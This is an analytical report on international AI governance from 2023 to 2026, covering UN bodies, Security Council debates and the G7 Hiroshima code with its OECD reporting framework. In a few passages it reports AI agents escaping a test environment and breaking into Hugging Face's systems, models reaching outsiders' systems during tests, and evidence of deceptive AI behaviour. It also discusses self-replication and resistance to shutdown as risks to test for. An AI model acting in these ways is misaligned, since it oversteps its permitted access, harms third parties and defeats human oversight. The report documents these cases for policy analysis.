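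The governments that matter most would be much harder to persuade. The IAEA's full safeguards apply to states that have given up nuclear weapons. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts from full inspection. An AI agency would have to start with these two countries, and each could veto any Security Council sanctions against it.

States also need a reason to join. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme supports more than 140 countries, according to the UN. An AI agency might offer access to models. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues suggested a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire advanced systems and distribute them to countries that lack them, though they doubted whether such countries could make full use of them without further help. Access is also less attractive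 if, as Guterres said, powerful models are already widely available.

Belfield prefers to offer access to chips. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", which serves the role of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. This would be a strong incentive for a country with no other supplier, but a weaker one for China, which has strong reasons to make its own chips and could see the agreement as an extension of the American export controls it already faces. Belfield builds his agreement on those controls and combines it with a joint AI project led by the United States, which would do little to ease China's suspicions.

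### Aviation and climate science as models

In July Guterres named two other models for a new UN body, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They do very different jobs from the IAEA, so by naming all three he left open what the new body would do.

ICAO sets safety standards that governments and industry develop together, and national regulators apply them. A plane that takes off in New York can therefore land in Geneva without a new safety audit. Countries have a strong reason to comply, because others can refuse access to their airlines if they don't. An AI organisation modelled on ICAO would audit national regulators and would not need to send its own inspectors into data centres. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar organisation in 2023. Belfield explains that theirs would certify whole jurisdictions,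 while the one in Belfield's own proposal would monitor companies and computing facilities directly.

Certification's main advantage is that it requires less of governments. A state that will not admit foreign inspectors to its most valuable data centres might accept a review of its laws. But the reviewers would have to trust the national regulator to catch a secret training run, including one that its own government wanted. Ho and colleagues also drew on ICAO in describing an organisation that would set standards for advanced AI and monitor compliance, and they treated inspections of data centres as a more intrusive option.

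The advisory body pointed out that aviation standards also rest on a mature technology whose civilian uses are easy to separate from military ones. General-purpose AI is not mature, and its civilian and military uses are not easy to separate. In 2023 no country had an established method of testing frontier models that others could certify. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes how the aviation and shipping bodies combine standards, audits and accident investigations, but it also concludes that governments cannot simply copy an existing institution for AI.

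In the IPCC, scientists review the published research on climate change, and governments use their reports in negotiations. It has no inspectors and sets no standards. An AI version was the easiest of the three to create because it wouldn't need access to trade secrets or threaten anyone's lead in AI. Ho and colleagues proposed one as a "Commission on Frontier AI" and worried mainly that governments would politicise it. The commission could help governments agree on how serious the danger is, but they would still have to act on it themselves.

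### The advisory body declines to recommend an agency

Guterres launched his advisory body on 26 October 2023, the day Sunak spoke about extinction at the Royal Society. It had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from over 2,000 nominations, according to the UN. Guterres's tone had changed since June. In his launch remarks (*António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) on launching the Secretary-General's Advisory Body*), he said he would not go into "a host of doomsday scenarios". He talked about disinformation, bias, surveillance and fraud, and at greater length about how AI could help poor countries.

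The UN AI Advisory Body published its first conclusions in December, in the *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023). It wrote that nobody could rule out "rogue AI escaping control". It proposed no single institution, but listed the tasks that needed doing and roughly estimated how long each would take to set up. Scientific assessments would take 6 to 12 months and common standards 12 to 24. Enforcement, verification and an emergency response, including "off-switches", would take 36 months, or until the end of 2026.

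This approach made sense because arguing over which existing agency AI most resembles can distract from what a new agency would do. It also moved the discussion away from a single powerful agency. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted the following March that many people now expected several overlapping institutions for particular uses and effects of AI.

In its final report of September 2024, the advisory body considered an agency at length but did not recommend one for the time being. After consulting widely, its members wrote that "the case for an agency with reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement powers" had not yet been made. They also wanted proposals that the UN could carry out within a year, and governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation.

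The advisory body thought the comparison with the IAEA had clear limits. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials, and states control much of what is needed to make a nuclear weapon. The IAEA's founders were dealing with weapons that are expensive to build and difficult to hide, whereas AI weapons are likely to be neither. This seems right about a drone or a piece of malicious software. It is less convincing about frontier models, which are very expensive to train and are the basis of Belfield's case. The disagreement is partly about what the agency would be for. The advisory body is right that the nuclear model doesn't fit an agency meant to stop every harmful use of AI, but OpenAI and Belfield had a narrower purpose in mind.

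The advisory body's members were less consistent about timing. They suggested reconsidering an agency if developers seemed likely to build uncontrollable systems, if someone deployed systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, or if signs of superintelligence appeared. But they also warned that, because AI is fast and opaque, waiting for a threat to emerge might mean responding too late. Negotiating and ratifying a treaty takes years, so if governments start only when a developer is about to lose control of a system, they will almost certainly finish after it happens. The members proposed that scientists monitor for threats, but this helps only if governments agree in advance on what they will do when the scientists warn of one.

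Belfield, writing the same month, saw more agreement than the advisory body did. He argued that the main powers already accepted that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that tests of new models would show how serious the threat was. He did not expect an agency soon either. In his plan, national AI safety institutes would first test models and share their methods. Governments would then turn those methods into common standards, and trial inspections of data centres would come last.

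Many UN members also had a more immediate complaint, that they had been left out of existing AI agreements. The advisory body looked at seven prominent AI agreements and initiatives from outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none of them. Only the G7 countries had joined all seven. A government with no say in the existing rules and few computers of its own was unlikely to see an agency to inspect other countries' supercomputers as its first priority. This helps explain why the body recommended a fund, a training network and a regular dialogue among all countries. Its other four recommendations were a scientific panel, a standards exchange, a data framework and a small AI office.

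### The panel and the dialogue

The General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the dialogue in 2025 by resolution 79/325 (Fudan University, 2026). The panel summarises research for all countries, and the dialogue gives the 193 member states a place to discuss it with companies, academics and civil society. The dialogue's stated aims include sharing good practice and closing the digital divide, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. Neither body can inspect data centres, and the UN had chosen the least demanding of Guterres's three models for the companies and states that lead in AI.

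The panel's 40 members first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. Yoshua Bengio, one of the two chairs, cited growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI. In the announcement by the UN (2026), he said science could not guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". So the UN's scientists were discussing both misuse and loss of control, which most diplomats had ignored before 2023. The panel also covers other subjects, including health, jobs, culture and child safety.

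According to the same announcement, the panel found that governments need evidence to act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. The advisory body had made much the same point two years earlier when it decided against recommending an agency. Guterres drew a more urgent conclusion at the report's launch, telling governments, "Do not wait" (UN (2026)). But he promised that his next proposal would be to help countries build their own expertise.

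The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Guterres told participants that developers were deploying AI faster than anyone could keep up with, "including the people building it".

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objected that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and that this omission would carry over into policy. The omission is odd for a body that wants governments to act, because governments need a developer to regulate. But Salvaggio acknowledged that elsewhere in the report the panel attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

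In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) challenged the panel's independence, reporting that it had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics had made a similar charge in Washington and London in 2023, and it is especially damaging to the panel, whose only power is its credibility. Governments can also undermine that credibility. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a panel needs to understand politics without letting politicians influence its findings. The panel's first full report is due in 2027, and the dialogue will meet again in New York that May.

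## July 2023: the Security Council's first debate on AI

Guterres named his three models for a new UN body on 18 July 2023, at the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI. The meeting was held then mostly because Britain had the Council's presidency that month and would not have it again for more than a year, long after the summit Sunak was planning. The UK government had announced both the debate and the summit on 7 June in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview by an independent group that follows the Council's work, treats the debate as part of a wider British campaign.

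British diplomats did not plan a debate about extinction. The United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President on Programme of Work for July* records that when reporters asked Britain's ambassador, Barbara Woodward, about the risks of AI on 3 July, she mentioned unregulated autonomous weapons and AI in control of nuclear weapons. The concept note attached to Woodward (2023), *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*, went a little further. The British wrote that experts had warned that more general AI, "as yet undeveloped", might "endanger humanity", and they listed biosecurity and the design of weapons of mass destruction among the "AI frontier risks".

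None of the note's three guiding questions was about these dangers. Britain asked members how to promote responsible AI, how the UN could use it in peacekeeping, and how the Council could stop it from making conflicts worse. Most diplomats answered without mentioning extinction.

### The three briefings

Guterres spoke first. As he had in June, he relied on the developers' authority, saying that the creators of generative AI had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". His own warning was about malicious use by terrorists, criminals or states, which he said could cause "horrific levels of death and destruction".

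Most of his requests to governments concerned weapons and terrorism. He wanted a treaty by 2026 banning autonomous weapons that work without human control, an agreement that people must always control nuclear weapons, and oversight of AI in counter-terrorism. Only the proposed UN body was broad enough to cover existential risk. He argued that the UN had a mandate for such long-term dangers because its Charter refers to protecting "succeeding generations". This is a generous reading, since that passage is about saving them from war.

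Jack Clark of Anthropic spoke to the Council because AI companies knew things that governments did not, and that gap was his main complaint. According to the UN Security Council's verbatim record, he told members that they could not leave the development of AI "solely to private-sector actors". He said AI systems were a threat because they could be misused and were unpredictable, and that subtle faults might appear only after a system's release. He also suggested thinking of AI as human labour that anyone can buy and that keeps getting cheaper and more capable. Selling such labour brings political influence, and at the time only companies were selling it.

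Clark argued that AI systems should be tested as rigorously as people in the emergency services and the military who do comparable work. But there were no standards or even best practices for testing frontier systems for discrimination, misuse or safety, so governments depended on what companies told them. Testing was also a modest request from Anthropic, which would have to follow the rules. Clark said that any approach starting with "grand policy ideas" and no measurements would fail, which was an argument for putting off licences and treaties. He was right that nobody could enforce a limit on dangerous abilities without a way to detect them. He did not mention extinction, although Anthropic's chief executive had signed the statement on it seven weeks earlier.

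Yi Zeng was the only person to use the word "extinction" in the debate. He said that both "near-term and long-term AI" carried a risk of human extinction, and stressed that this was his personal view. Zeng was a late addition. Two weeks earlier, Security Council Report still expected the outside experts to be Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the Chinese technology investor Kai-Fu Lee.

Zeng did not think that existing AI was clever. He said chatbots only process information, understand nothing and should never say "I". In the near term, he worried that such a system might exploit human weaknesses without knowing what humans, life or death are. He did not explain how this would lead to everyone's death, so the argument was much weaker than his longer-term worry about a superintelligence with no reason to protect people. But he used it to argue that states should not let AI make life-and-death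 decisions, or negotiate with other countries for them, because it could amplify deception and distrust.

Zeng also suggested that the Council set up a working group on AI, in which experts would study near-term and long-term dangers and advise members. No member took up the idea in its statement.

### What the 15 members raised

The table lists the members' statements in speaking order and shows whether each member raised existential danger, loss of control over AI in general, or weapons of mass destruction. Calls for human control of autonomous weapons appear under other risks because they belong to the older Geneva talks.

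| Member | Existential danger | Loss of control | Weapons of mass destruction | Other risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | – | – | Yes | Disinformation, strategic stability |
| Japan | – | – | – | Terrorism, military use |
| Mozambique | If evidence emerges | Yes | – | Misinformation, scams, terrorism |
| United Arab Emirates | – | – | – | Disinformation, bias |
| China | – | Yes | – | Terrorism, inequality, military use |
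| United States | – | – | – | Disinformation, bias, repression |
| Brazil | – | – | Yes | Bias, autonomous weapons |
| Switzerland | – | – | – | Disinformation, bias |
| Ghana | – | – | – | Autonomous weapons, terrorism |
| France | – | – | – | Disinformation, cyberattacks |
| Ecuador | Yes | Yes, as "alignment" | Yes | Autonomous weapons, surveillance |
| Malta | – | – | – | Cyberattacks, autonomous weapons |
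| Gabon | – | – | – | Terrorism, cyberattacks |
| Albania | Others' warnings only | – | Yes | Disinformation, bias |
| Russia | – | – | – | Western misuse, inequality |

Six of the 15 members raised at least one of the three, while 13 mentioned false information. A few cases are debatable. Japan's minister said that people "can and should control AI", which hints that they might fail to, and Ghana's ambassador spoke of technologies that could "unleash disaster of global proportions".

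Ecuador's ambassador, Hernán Pérez Loose, came closest to the concerns of AI researchers. He explained alignment as the problem of ensuring that AI's discoveries "will serve us rather than destroy us", and compared it to the questions that Einstein and Oppenheimer had asked themselves. Ecuador wanted a legally binding framework for AI. Mozambique's deputy minister, Manuel Gonçalves, said that some models already had capabilities beyond "the understanding and control of their creators". He supported a treaty only if there was credible evidence of an existential risk, but did not say what evidence would be credible. He also claimed that AI models had become "self-programming machines" in a continuous loop of self-improvement, which was not true of any model in 2023.

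China's position probably mattered most for what came next. Ambassador Zhang Jun wanted to keep AI from "running away from us like a wild horse" and to ensure people could "press the pause button at critical moments". He was asking for the ability to stop AI, not for the halt to training that the Future of Life Institute had demanded in March. Zhang also said that leading companies should avoid developing risky technologies that might have serious consequences. British officials preparing a summit on frontier AI could see that a Chinese diplomat would discuss loss of control in public.

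In the same speech, Zhang criticized "certain developed countries" for building "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing other countries' technological development. He named no one, but the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China the previous October. China wanted rules negotiated under the UN, with developing countries fully involved, and wanted each country to keep a system of governance suited to its own conditions. These demands are compatible with safety standards but would make it harder to impose the same standard on every country.

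The US representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, pointed to Biden's meeting with AI companies on 4 May, a voluntary framework for managing risks, and a proposed declaration on military AI. He warned governments not to use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people", but did not mention extinction or loss of control. His statement was consistent with Biden's public remarks in May and June.

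More surprisingly, James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, did not repeat the warning from his own government's concept note that AI might endanger humanity. He mentioned weapons of mass destruction, but referred to anything larger only as "the risks to humanity". This was probably because ministries fell back on positions they already had. Few had one on superintelligence, though most had one on autonomous weapons or disinformation.

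### Was the Council the right place?

The day before the debate, Security Council Report predicted that members would disagree on whether the Council should deal with AI at all. Brazil, Ghana and Russia had objections, for different reasons.

Brazil's ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, had ChatGPT write the opening paragraph of his speech. He warned members not to "overly securitize the topic". Securitising a subject means treating it mainly as a threat, which tends to put it in the hands of security bodies such as the Council. França Danese wanted the General Assembly to lead the long-term discussion because, he argued, companies had developed AI mostly for civilian purposes and its peaceful uses would affect societies most. But he also gave a "very stern warning" about AI and weapons of mass destruction, so he evidently saw some role for the Council.

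Ghana's ambassador, Harold Agyeman, objected on grounds of legitimacy, saying that writing principles for AI should not be "the preserve of the Security Council" because the wider UN membership had an equal stake. The other 178 UN members were not on the Council. His objection holds even if AI is plainly a threat to peace, because countries have less reason to follow rules they had no part in writing.

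Russia questioned whether there was a threat to discuss. Its representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, spoke last and said that Britain had offered "no concrete arguments" connecting AI with international peace and security. He thought that experts would probably need years to assess the risks, and that the Council would only duplicate existing talks on autonomous weapons and digital security. He had also asked an AI system, and he told the Council that it agreed with him, although it had answered that AI "can pose certain threats to international peace and security" and had listed three.

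He then argued that the real danger came from Western governments and companies that manipulated AI for political ends. Russia opposed any "supranational oversight bodies" for AI, a position that would rule out an inspectorate like the one Guterres had welcomed. This objection did not depend on evidence about AI, so better evidence was unlikely to change it.

Switzerland, Malta and Albania thought the Council should at least monitor AI. Switzerland's representative, Pascale Baeriswyl, proposed a compromise in which the Council would watch for threats and follow the General Assembly's guidance on the law.

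Brazil and Ghana had a strong case on most of what members discussed, because the Council has no special competence in bias, jobs or unequal access to technology. It has a much stronger claim to deal with catastrophic risk, which most members did not raise. In 2004 it required every state to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of terrorists, which is a precedent for acting on the misuse of AI. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to peace although there had been no attack, which is a looser precedent for acting on accidents and loss of control.

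### No resolution, and three more years of talk

The meeting lasted two hours and ten minutes. Members adopted neither a resolution nor a presidential statement, a text that needs the agreement of all 15. Britain had not planned any outcome, so this was not a failure of negotiation. The debate put governments' positions on the public record and gave Guterres a high-profile occasion to announce his advisory board.

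The United States held the next formal debate on AI in December 2024, under Secretary of State Antony Blinken. According to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the invited experts were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Yann LeCun of Meta, who had opposed the six-month pause. The United Nations reported that LeCun had no doubt AI would one day surpass human intellectual abilities, but expected it to bring "a new period of enlightenment for humanity".

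The tone was darker in September 2025, when South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired a debate with Yoshua Bengio among the speakers. Lee (2025), in *President Lee Jae Myung’s address at UN Security Council open debate*, borrowed Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to a "very cute tiger cub" that might grow up to devour people. The word "existential" had become common enough to appear in the UN's official summary of the meeting, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, but there it referred to misuse of AI, especially by armed forces. Agreement on a text was still difficult, and only France, Denmark and Greece joined Slovenia's joint statement on AI that December, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

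The Council did not hold a meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI until 23 September 2026, by which time it had incidents to discuss. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, taking about 17,600 actions over five days. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its own models reached outsiders' systems during tests. Bengio told ambassadors that the agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". He acknowledged that many people suspected the companies of exaggerating the danger for publicity, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour.

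The companies also described the risks more explicitly than they had in 2023. Clark had spoken then of misuse and unpredictability, whereas Dario Amodei now named loss of control as one of two major risks. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with common tests and a system for reporting serious incidents. Sam Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, whose company was the victim, disagreed with the emphasis and worried more about a few companies and countries having powerful AI while others did not. He also warned against science-fiction imagery.

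France, which presided, answered the old objection to the Council as the forum by arguing that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which brings the subject within the Council's remit, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The incidents also weakened Russia's 2023 complaint that nobody had offered concrete arguments. But Russia's representative still insisted that each state should decide on controls for itself, according to Shang and Tan's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026).

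The American position had hardened. In 2023 DeLaurentis had welcomed further Council discussions on when and how to act against the misuse of AI. Now Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that rapid progress was no reason to pause. *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) reported that China again called for shared governance. Better evidence had made the discussion easier to hold but had not brought the permanent members closer to a common rule, and by early December the discussion had produced no resolution on catastrophic AI risk.

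At the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, compared with five in 2022. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), the Security Council discussed AI and drones in war on 24 November 2026, and Guterres told it that "killer robots must have no place in our future".

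## May to December 2023: the G7 Hiroshima AI Process and its code for developers

The G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, when Japan hosted them in that city. Their governments had been working towards a text on AI for two months when the Security Council debated the subject for two hours in July without adopting one. In October the process produced a voluntary code of conduct, in which the seven governments and the European Union asked companies to check, before releasing a model, whether it could copy itself or help someone build a biological weapon.

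### A mandate from before the extinction warnings

At the Hiroshima summit of 19 to 21 May, the G7 leaders saw a need to "immediately take stock of the opportunities and challenges of generative AI", as quoted in IET's *G7 nations create working group to establish common AI standards*. They told their ministers to set up a working group and hold discussions by the end of the year. Their list of possible subjects, from copyright to disinformation, was almost the same as the digital ministers' list from April. The leaders added the deadline and, according to RTÉ, the help of the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI.

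The list did not include mass deaths or loss of control, partly because of timing. OpenAI's post on superintelligence, Sunak's meeting with the three chief executives and the statement on extinction all came in the ten days after the summit. But the call for a pause was already two months old, and earlier in the week of the summit Sam Altman had told a US Senate panel that governments would need to intervene to reduce the risks of "increasingly powerful models".

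The leaders chose subjects on which officials already had complaints. Italy had taken ChatGPT offline that spring to investigate a possible breach of personal data rules, according to Carrier Management (2023). The leaders offered their list only as examples, so negotiators could add weapons later without a new mandate.

Over the summer the OECD sent the G7 members a questionnaire about generative AI, and in September it published the results in *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Canada's privacy commissioner told Parliament in October that disinformation was the members' top concern and privacy their third (openparliament.ca, 2023). The G7 digital ministers summarised the members' main concerns as transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, security and safety (G7, 2023).

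These results do not show that the governments had considered catastrophe and dismissed it. The OECD asked about generative AI, and officials who pictured a program that writes and draws would naturally think of fake news. "Security and safety" may also have included weapons. With so few respondents, one or two governments could move a risk up or down the ranking. The OECD describes the results as a snapshot of trends in the first half of 2023, and most of that period had passed before the extinction statement came out. Still, the negotiators had these priorities in front of them when they began to draft.

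### How the weapons got into the text

On 7 September the ministers promised to write principles and a code for developers, and called the code "one of the most urgent priorities for global society". They listed ten possible principles. The first was that developers would "take appropriate safety measures and consider societal risks prior to deployment". None of the ten mentioned weapons or self-replication. The ministers also suggested joint research projects on how to recognise disinformation made with AI.

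By October there were eleven draft principles, and the European Commission asked the public to comment on them, according to the European Office of Cyprus's *Commission gathers views on G7 Guiding Principles on generative Artificial Intelligence*. The eleventh, the only heading the governments added that autumn, covers training data, personal data and intellectual property in the final version. The governments had also started with privacy and copyright.

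The more extreme dangers appear in the detailed text of the code rather than its headings. The G7 probably took them from voluntary commitments that seven American companies had made at the White House in July. The companies had promised to test their models for help with weapons, hacking skills and self-replication, in wording very close to what the G7 later used. Inflection AI, one of the seven, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code "builds on existing commitments" of this kind. If the G7 did draw on the White House commitments, its governments could ask all developers for tests that the leading ones had already agreed to run, without first settling how likely a catastrophe was.

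In the G7 (2023) statement of 30 October, the leaders welcomed the eleven principles and the code. President Biden signed an executive order on AI the same day. The leaders also asked their ministers for a work plan by the end of the year, and in December the ministers adopted a Comprehensive Policy Framework. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists its four parts: the OECD's survey report, the principles, the code and the joint projects. The October principles and code were for developers. In December the ministers extended the principles, but not the code, to everyone who designs, deploys or uses advanced AI.

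### Law or promises

The G7 could agree on a code quickly because its members did not have to agree on whether a law should follow. The European Union was finishing its AI Act, a binding law with fines, while the United States had so far relied on the companies' promises. Japan had no general law on AI and preferred guidelines.

The negotiators worded the texts to accommodate this disagreement. In September the ministers said that countries might apply the principles through anything "from legal frameworks, to voluntary commitments". In the code, the governments asked developers to follow the actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". A European official could read this as a stopgap until the AI Act took effect, while an American or Japanese official could read it without expecting any law, since an "approach" need not be a law.

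The Brussels think tank CERRE (2023) urged G7 members to adapt the AI Act's method, which puts the heaviest duties on the riskiest uses, to generative AI. But Europeans were also divided. In November, France, Germany and Italy argued that the EU should govern foundation models through mandatory codes of conduct, and opposed the stricter rules that the European Parliament wanted. If the G7 had insisted on binding rules, it would almost certainly not have agreed on a text in 2023.

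### The eleven actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is eight pages long. Developers should:

1. Test for risks and reduce them throughout development, including before release.
2. After release, look for flaws, incidents and misuse and deal with them, for example by paying outsiders who report problems.
3. Publish a report on each significant new release, covering its abilities, its limits and the results of safety tests.
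4. Share information about incidents and dangerous capabilities with other developers, governments, researchers and civil society.
5. Adopt and publish policies on risk management and privacy, and train staff in them.
6. Protect models, servers and data against hackers and disloyal employees.
7. Use watermarks or similar techniques to mark AI-generated content, where this is technically feasible.
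8. Give priority to research on risks and to investment in reducing them.
9. Give priority to AI that helps with problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help to write international technical standards, and use them where appropriate.
11. Manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The code addresses copyright, privacy and disinformation, which had all come up in the spring's discussions. It does not contain the words "catastrophic", "existential" or "extinction".

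### What developers should test for

Under the first action, developers should combine their own tests with independent external ones, including red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They should test in secure environments and at several points, "in particular before deployment", act on the results, and keep records that let others trace how they built the system. These steps are meant to ensure that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks", a phrase that recalls the OECD's 2019 principles. Unlike in 2019, the governments listed dangers to look for.

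The first risk listed for developers to examine is that a model might "lower barriers to entry" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including for non-state groups, at any stage from design to use. The second is offensive cyber capabilities, meaning the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The governments accepted that a developer might reasonably leave these capabilities in, because defenders need the same skills, but made no such exception for the weapons.

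Under the code, developers should also consider whether a model could control physical systems, interfere with critical infrastructure, copy itself or train other models. The Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 for self-replication before its launch in March. Seven months later, the G7 leaders endorsed a list of risks that included self-replication.

The rest of the list covers bias, threats to democracy and privacy, and the risk that an event sets off a chain reaction with serious effects on "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". This last risk is the closest the governments came to describing a catastrophe.

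The code's list of risks covers misuse better than loss of control. It includes models copying themselves, which is one way people could lose control of them. But the governments did not ask developers to test whether a model deceives its testers or resists being switched off. They also did not ask for a way to shut a model down, which the OECD's members added to their own principles only in 2024.

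Developers need only "devote attention" to these dangers "as appropriate", and the governments set no level at which a danger becomes unacceptable. GPT-4 had sometimes saved OpenAI's testers several hours of research on weapons, and two honest developers could read the code and disagree about whether that was a lowered barrier or just a convenience. In July, Jack Clark had told the Security Council that there were no agreed standards for such tests. The code leaves that problem to the developers, who are to help write the standards.

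### Whom the code covers

The code is for "organizations developing the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models. Companies, universities, charities and public bodies may all endorse it. The governments set no threshold of training compute or capability, so each organisation must decide for itself whether its systems count as the most advanced. This keeps the code from going out of date, but it also makes it easy for a developer to conclude that the code doesn't apply to it.

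It is also unclear whether a company that fine-tunes another firm's model is "developing" an advanced system. The code is even harder to apply to models that anyone can download. It says developers should protect a model's parameters against "unsanctioned release", which seems to allow a release that the company has approved. But once other people run copies on their own computers, the developer has little chance of carrying out the monitoring for misuse that the second action recommends.

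### An example: a model that helps with a pathogen

Suppose a developer is a month from releasing a model, and its testers find that people without scientific training are far better at planning work with a dangerous pathogen when they use the model than when they use a search engine.

The developer should first record the result and reduce the risk. It might train the model to refuse such questions, filter its answers, or offer it only to vetted laboratories, and then test it again, ideally with outside experts. The governments wrote that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "facilitate terrorism" or pose "substantial risks to safety", but they did not say that the developer must cancel the release. If the safeguards kept failing, releasing the model would go against the code, but the developer judges whether the remaining risk is substantial.

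Under the code, a developer should also guard the model's parameters closely, since a thief could remove the safeguards with some fine-tuning. It should share what it has found with other developers and, "as appropriate", with public authorities, though the governments named no authority and set no deadline. On release, it should publish the results of its safety tests. Details of a biological test might help people who want to cause harm, and the code has no clear rule for resolving that conflict. After release, the developer should watch for users who get round the safeguards.

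If the developer does none of this and releases the model on schedule, the code provides for no inspection or fine, and an injured third party has nowhere to complain. Under the reporting system that the OECD set up later, a developer that had filed a report could be removed from a web page if it acted inconsistently with that report or gave inaccurate information, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. This doesn't apply to a developer that never reported.

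National law may be stricter. The EU and California now require developers to report certain incidents, but their rules also have gaps. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. A worrying laboratory test result does not necessarily count as an incident.

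### Checking on the developers

The governments had promised in the code to propose ways of monitoring it, but they took more than a year to do so. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find a method, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). After a trial that summer, the OECD launched a reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* reports that thirteen companies committed to take part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

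Participating organisations answer a questionnaire, which in its first version had 39 questions on topics such as how they find risks, protect their systems and handle incidents. The OECD checks that each organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, then publishes the answers in full without verifying them. To be eligible in the first round, an organisation had to be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's AI principles. This seems to exclude Chinese developers, since China is in none of these groups.

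The OECD published 25 reports in 2025, nine of them from Japan. *How are AI developers managing risks?*, the OECD's own analysis of the first 20, is fairly positive. It found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and using AI to examine other models.

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) were more critical in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. The group, mostly from two Washington think tanks, read 24 reports, received 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. They found most answers in the reports general and hard to verify. Companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and often did not make clear whether a measure was in place or only planned. This was partly because many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?",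 which encourages companies to answer yes.

Bogen and colleagues also noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny, with plenty of staff to write a detailed answer, sometimes gave less detail than others and linked to their own publications instead. They list Anthropic's report at 10 pages and Microsoft's at 60. TELUS Digital, a Canadian IT company, filed 43 pages, though it marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and only one concentrated on its models. The reports may therefore not show whether a particular model was tested for its ability to help with biological weapons.

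Participants told Bogen and colleagues that writing the reports helped them find gaps and work out who was responsible for what. Business customers can also use the reports to question a supplier. But Bogen and colleagues could not identify a clear way in which publishing them makes systems safer. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped to design the framework filed a report. When researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed ranking or scoring the reports, the participating companies they consulted objected.

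Binding law may be influencing companies' governance more than the voluntary Hiroshima code. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) noted that the reports filed by OpenAI, Google and others emphasise EU legislation as a guide to their governance. The French safety centre CeSIA compared the revised questionnaire with the AI Act and its code of practice, and found that 80% of the questions address matters the EU rules cover, according to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*. A company that already complies in Europe can mostly reuse the same evidence for its Hiroshima report, though the report differs in being public.

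### The position in late 2026

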